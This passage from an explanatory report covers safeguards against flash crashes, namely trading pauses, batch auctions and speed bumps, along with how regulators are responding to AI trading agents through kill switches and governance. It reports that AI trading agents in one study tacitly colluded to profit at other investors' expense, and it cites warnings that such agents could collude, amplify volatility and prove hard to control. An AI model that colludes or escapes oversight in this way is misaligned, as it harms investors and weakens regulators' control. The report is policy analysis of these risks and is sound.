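Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?*, studied the pauses in single American stocks that followed the 2010 crash. They compared paused stocks with similar stocks that kept trading, which provides much better evidence than a single day's events. Pauses tended to break the price trend and helped the market find a new price, but volatility and spreads were higher afterwards. Traders also behaved differently when they expected a pause. Pauses therefore seem to help by giving people time to reconsider the price, but they also seem to make trading more expensive when the market reopens.

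The effect of a trading pause also depends on how trading restarts. After the repeated pauses of August 2015, regulators changed the rules so that other exchanges must wait for a share's main exchange to reopen trading in it. The safeguard can also fail. On 3 June 2024, a software problem affected the price bands for shares listed on the NYSE, and Berkshire Hathaway's most expensive shares, worth over $600,000 each, traded at $185.10. The exchange canceled the trades.

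### Batch auctions and speed bumps

The controls described so far do not stop traders from competing on speed. Budish and colleagues propose holding an auction every tenth of a second, which would remove most of the rewards for being faster.

Suppose the share in the model jumps from $10.00 to $10.04 while a market maker is still offering it at $10.01. In an auction, the market maker can cancel its offer until the auction closes. If its equipment is a tenth of a millisecond slower than a sniper's, the difference matters only when the jump comes in the last tenth of a millisecond, or one time in a thousand. Even then, several snipers bidding for the same share raise its price to about $10.04, so the market maker loses almost nothing.

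Few exchanges have fully replaced continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. Cboe has run short periodic auctions in Europe since 2015 and in the United States since 2022, but only as an option beside continuous trading, and they handle a small share of volume. Taiwan's stock exchange used to match orders about every five seconds, fifty times the interval that Budish and colleagues suggest, but switched to continuous trading on 23 March 2020. The switch came close to the worst of the pandemic's market turmoil, so it is hard to judge its effect by comparing trading costs before and after.

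Speed bumps are a milder remedy. The American exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds. It also offers orders whose price follows the market, and its own computer updates these without the delay, before a sniper's order can arrive. The delay alone wouldn't protect a market maker, because its cancellations would be delayed too. IEX became a full exchange in 2016 and has won only a few percent of US share trading. NYSE American copied the delay in 2017 and dropped it two years later.

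Other exchanges have sought to delay only the orders that take existing offers, which gives market makers time to cancel. The SEC rejected a four-millisecond delay of this kind at Cboe's EDGA exchange in 2020 because Cboe had not shown that the delay would treat traders fairly. Canada allowed one at the exchange TSX Alpha, which in 2015 began to delay most such orders by one to three milliseconds. Researchers disagree about the result. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) found that market makers on Alpha avoided losses but that trading elsewhere became more expensive. *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (Anderson, Andrews and colleagues, 2018) found no evidence of an effect on trading costs across the whole market.

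These remedies address a cost to investors that Aquilina and colleagues estimate at about 0.005% of the amount traded. They would have done much less about the fund company's program in 2010, because it could have sold 9% of the volume in auctions just as it did in continuous trading.

### What regulators require and what they are considering

Breeden's 30 June speech *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) is the clearest official statement that existing rules may not be enough. She said that relying on a human in the loop for every action by an agent "is unlikely to be realistic" and that more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability may be needed. Going without human approval of each action would change trading less than it would change payments and investment advice, where people still approve most transactions. Nobody approves each high-frequency order now, and EU law relies on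 limits, monitoring and kill switches instead.

Breeden also wants regulators to ask whether the whole system can contain its agents' behavior, not just whether each firm manages its own models well. Agents that respond alike to the same trigger could amplify a crisis even if every firm had passed its tests. The Bank is exploring whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals, and whether markets need market-wide safeguards, such as circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading if faulty models cause a collapse. It hopes to study these questions in its simulated market, Project Logos. In September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

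A kill switch for AI trading would raise two problems that a general trading halt doesn't. The exchange would have to know which orders came from AI agents. EU rules already require firms to identify the algorithm behind an order, but the identifying code needn't show whether that algorithm follows fixed rules or learns. And if AI agents were placing most of the buy orders, switching them all off would leave human sellers with few buyers. A general halt avoids both problems, but it also blocks the value traders who might have ended the fall by buying.

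The AFM's report of 13 April 2026 focuses more on manipulation. According to TradeInformer, the AFM warns that AI trading systems can contribute to manipulation without explicit coordination, and that false information, like orders, can move markets. Its example is a group of Chinese funds traded on Nasdaq, which promoters marketed to small investors through social media and fake analyst videos before selling at the peak. The AFM wants firms to show where they use AI in trading, keep models explainable and report incidents. Firms must pay particular attention to AI in this year's compulsory RTS 6 self-assessments, a requirement closer to enforcement than anything in Breeden's speech.

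British officials and members of Parliament disagree about how urgent the risks from AI in finance are. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to serious harm, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns*. The Bank rejected that description and pointed to its simulations of herding, as Bruce reported for Reuters in April. That month the Bank's Financial Policy Committee judged that firms weren't yet using AI agents in ways that threatened the whole financial system, but that the risk could rise quickly.

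In November, Hall, a member of that committee, warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). Two weeks later, the Bank of England noted in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control agents, individually and in groups. The committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), and wanted safeguards to grow with agents' authority. In the October survey by the Bank and the FCA, 46% of firms had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% allowed broad autonomy.

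American regulators have mostly relied on their older rules. The futures regulator, the CFTC, proposed detailed requirements for trading firms in 2015 but withdrew them in 2020 and adopted general principles for exchanges instead. Its staff reminded firms in December 2024 that existing duties apply when they use AI. In 2025 the SEC withdrew a proposal on brokers' and advisers' use of predictive software, though that proposal dealt with conflicts of interest rather than market crashes.

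| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| US market access rule, price bands and market-wide halts | Binding |
| EU rules on testing, order limits, monitoring and kill switches | Binding |
| AFM's demand for closer attention to AI in self-assessments | Supervision under the binding EU rules |
| The 12 practices for responsible AI use from the Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial authorities | Guidance, with no legal force of its own |
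| A market-wide kill switch for faulty AI | Under study at the Bank of England |
| Public policy goals in trading agents' objectives | Under study at the Bank of England |

### Collusion without an agreement

The agents in Dou and colleagues' study earned extra profits at other investors' expense without communicating. Such behavior is hard to address under competition law, because American law on price-fixing requires an agreement and EU law requires an agreement or at least knowing coordination between firms. Companies that independently adopt the same profitable behavior generally break neither law.

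Rules against market manipulation reach further in the EU than in the United States, where they generally require intent or recklessness. EU law defines manipulation partly by its effect, so an order that gives a false signal about demand, or holds a price at an artificial level, may count as manipulation even if nobody intended that effect. Existing EU law can therefore sometimes punish the conduct the AFM warned about, which is manipulation without explicit coordination.

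Even the European definition probably doesn't cover an agent that trades less than it would under competition. No law obliges an investor to use all of its information. Hall's warning describes the risk, but it is not currently a binding rule. Regulators would first have to decide what trading agents should have done instead.

### The argument from trading to other economic agents

Some AI researchers regard financial markets as an early version of an economy in which AI agents buy, sell and negotiate for people and companies. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), mostly at Google DeepMind, discuss how to design such an economy in *Virtual Agent Economies*. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, survey the ways in which groups of AI systems can fail, including through collusion and through the kind of unstable feedback seen in the 2010 crash. Taken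 together, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many owners will give AI agents the authority to make transactions with one another.
2. These agents will often act faster than people can follow.
3. Agents that each do what their owner wants can together produce a result that none of the owners wants.
4. Flash crashes show that this already happens in markets run by much simpler software.
5. People should therefore design safeguards into agent economies in advance, because they may be unable to step in during a failure.

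The Bank's survey already shows authority spreading to automated systems, though very few firms have given them broad autonomy. It is less certain that speed will matter outside finance. Exchanges process messages in the order they arrive, so being a microsecond faster is valuable. An agent that orders office furniture gains almost nothing from that speed, and its owner can make it wait an hour for approval with little disadvantage.

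The claim that individually harmless actions can combine to cause harm has good support. Forced sales of cryptocurrency followed each exchange's rules, and the language-model agents in Wang and Saxena's simulation each made a defensible decision to sell but together pushed the price too low. The Financial Policy Committee also says that agents can cause harm together while pursuing their intended objectives.

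Flash crashes are mixed evidence about the risks of automated trading. A large, careless order played a major part in the 2010 crash, and the disruptions at Knight and Citigroup each began with ordinary mistakes inside the firm. Markets also crashed when people did the trading. The record supports the view that automation makes failures faster and spreads them further, but it doesn't show that interacting agents would have failed without a human error or an outside shock.

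Markets are also unusually interconnected. Thousands of programs track the same price, and each sale changes the data all the others receive. When an agent overpays for a hotel room, most other agents get no information about it. Shared models could still link agents by making them act alike. Ross and colleagues found that even different language models tended to make similar trades. A false report about a supplier might lead many companies' agents to cancel orders on the same morning, even if none of them had information about what the others did.

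The largest difference concerns the remedies. Exchange safeguards depend on features that become scarcer even within finance:

| What a safeguard needs | US share trading | Currency trading, as in 2016 | Public blockchains | Agents buying goods and services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A way to halt everything | Yes, all exchanges stop together | No, platforms act separately | Rarely | No |
| Complete records | Nearly, for regulators | Partial | Public, but without owners' names | Scattered among companies |
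| A way to cancel mistakes | Yes, for clearly wrong prices | Sometimes, on each platform | Rarely | Through refunds and contract law |
| A simple sign of trouble | A falling price | A falling price | A falling price | None that covers most transactions |

The sterling crash shows the weakness of a pause that doesn't cover every platform, since the one in Chicago didn't stop trading elsewhere. After the investigation of the 2010 crash, American regulators had exchanges and brokers build a single database of orders in shares and options, but it still leaves out futures, where the 2010 crash began.

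Tomašev and colleagues propose building some of these features into agent economies. They suggest limiting how easily trouble can spread from an agent economy to the human one, giving agents verifiable identities, and having automated monitors handle routine cases and refer difficult ones to people. An exchange can impose such conditions because traders have to use it. Agents that make deals by email or through hundreds of separate websites have no comparable central point where conditions can be imposed, and those that find the conditions burdensome could go elsewhere.

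Payment systems may be the closest substitute, since most purchases pass through them, and banks and card companies can already block or reverse many payments. Some financial institutions have started to restrict outside agents' automated access to customers' accounts, according to Business Quarter. But banks and card companies can use their power well only if they know which agent started a transaction, whom it represented and what it had permission to do. Business Quarter reports that firms still have to establish these facts, and that the Financial Policy Committee considers liability and compensation unresolved. Stopping payments would also do more damage than stopping share trading for 15 minutes, because people would be unable to buy food or pay wages until payments resumed.
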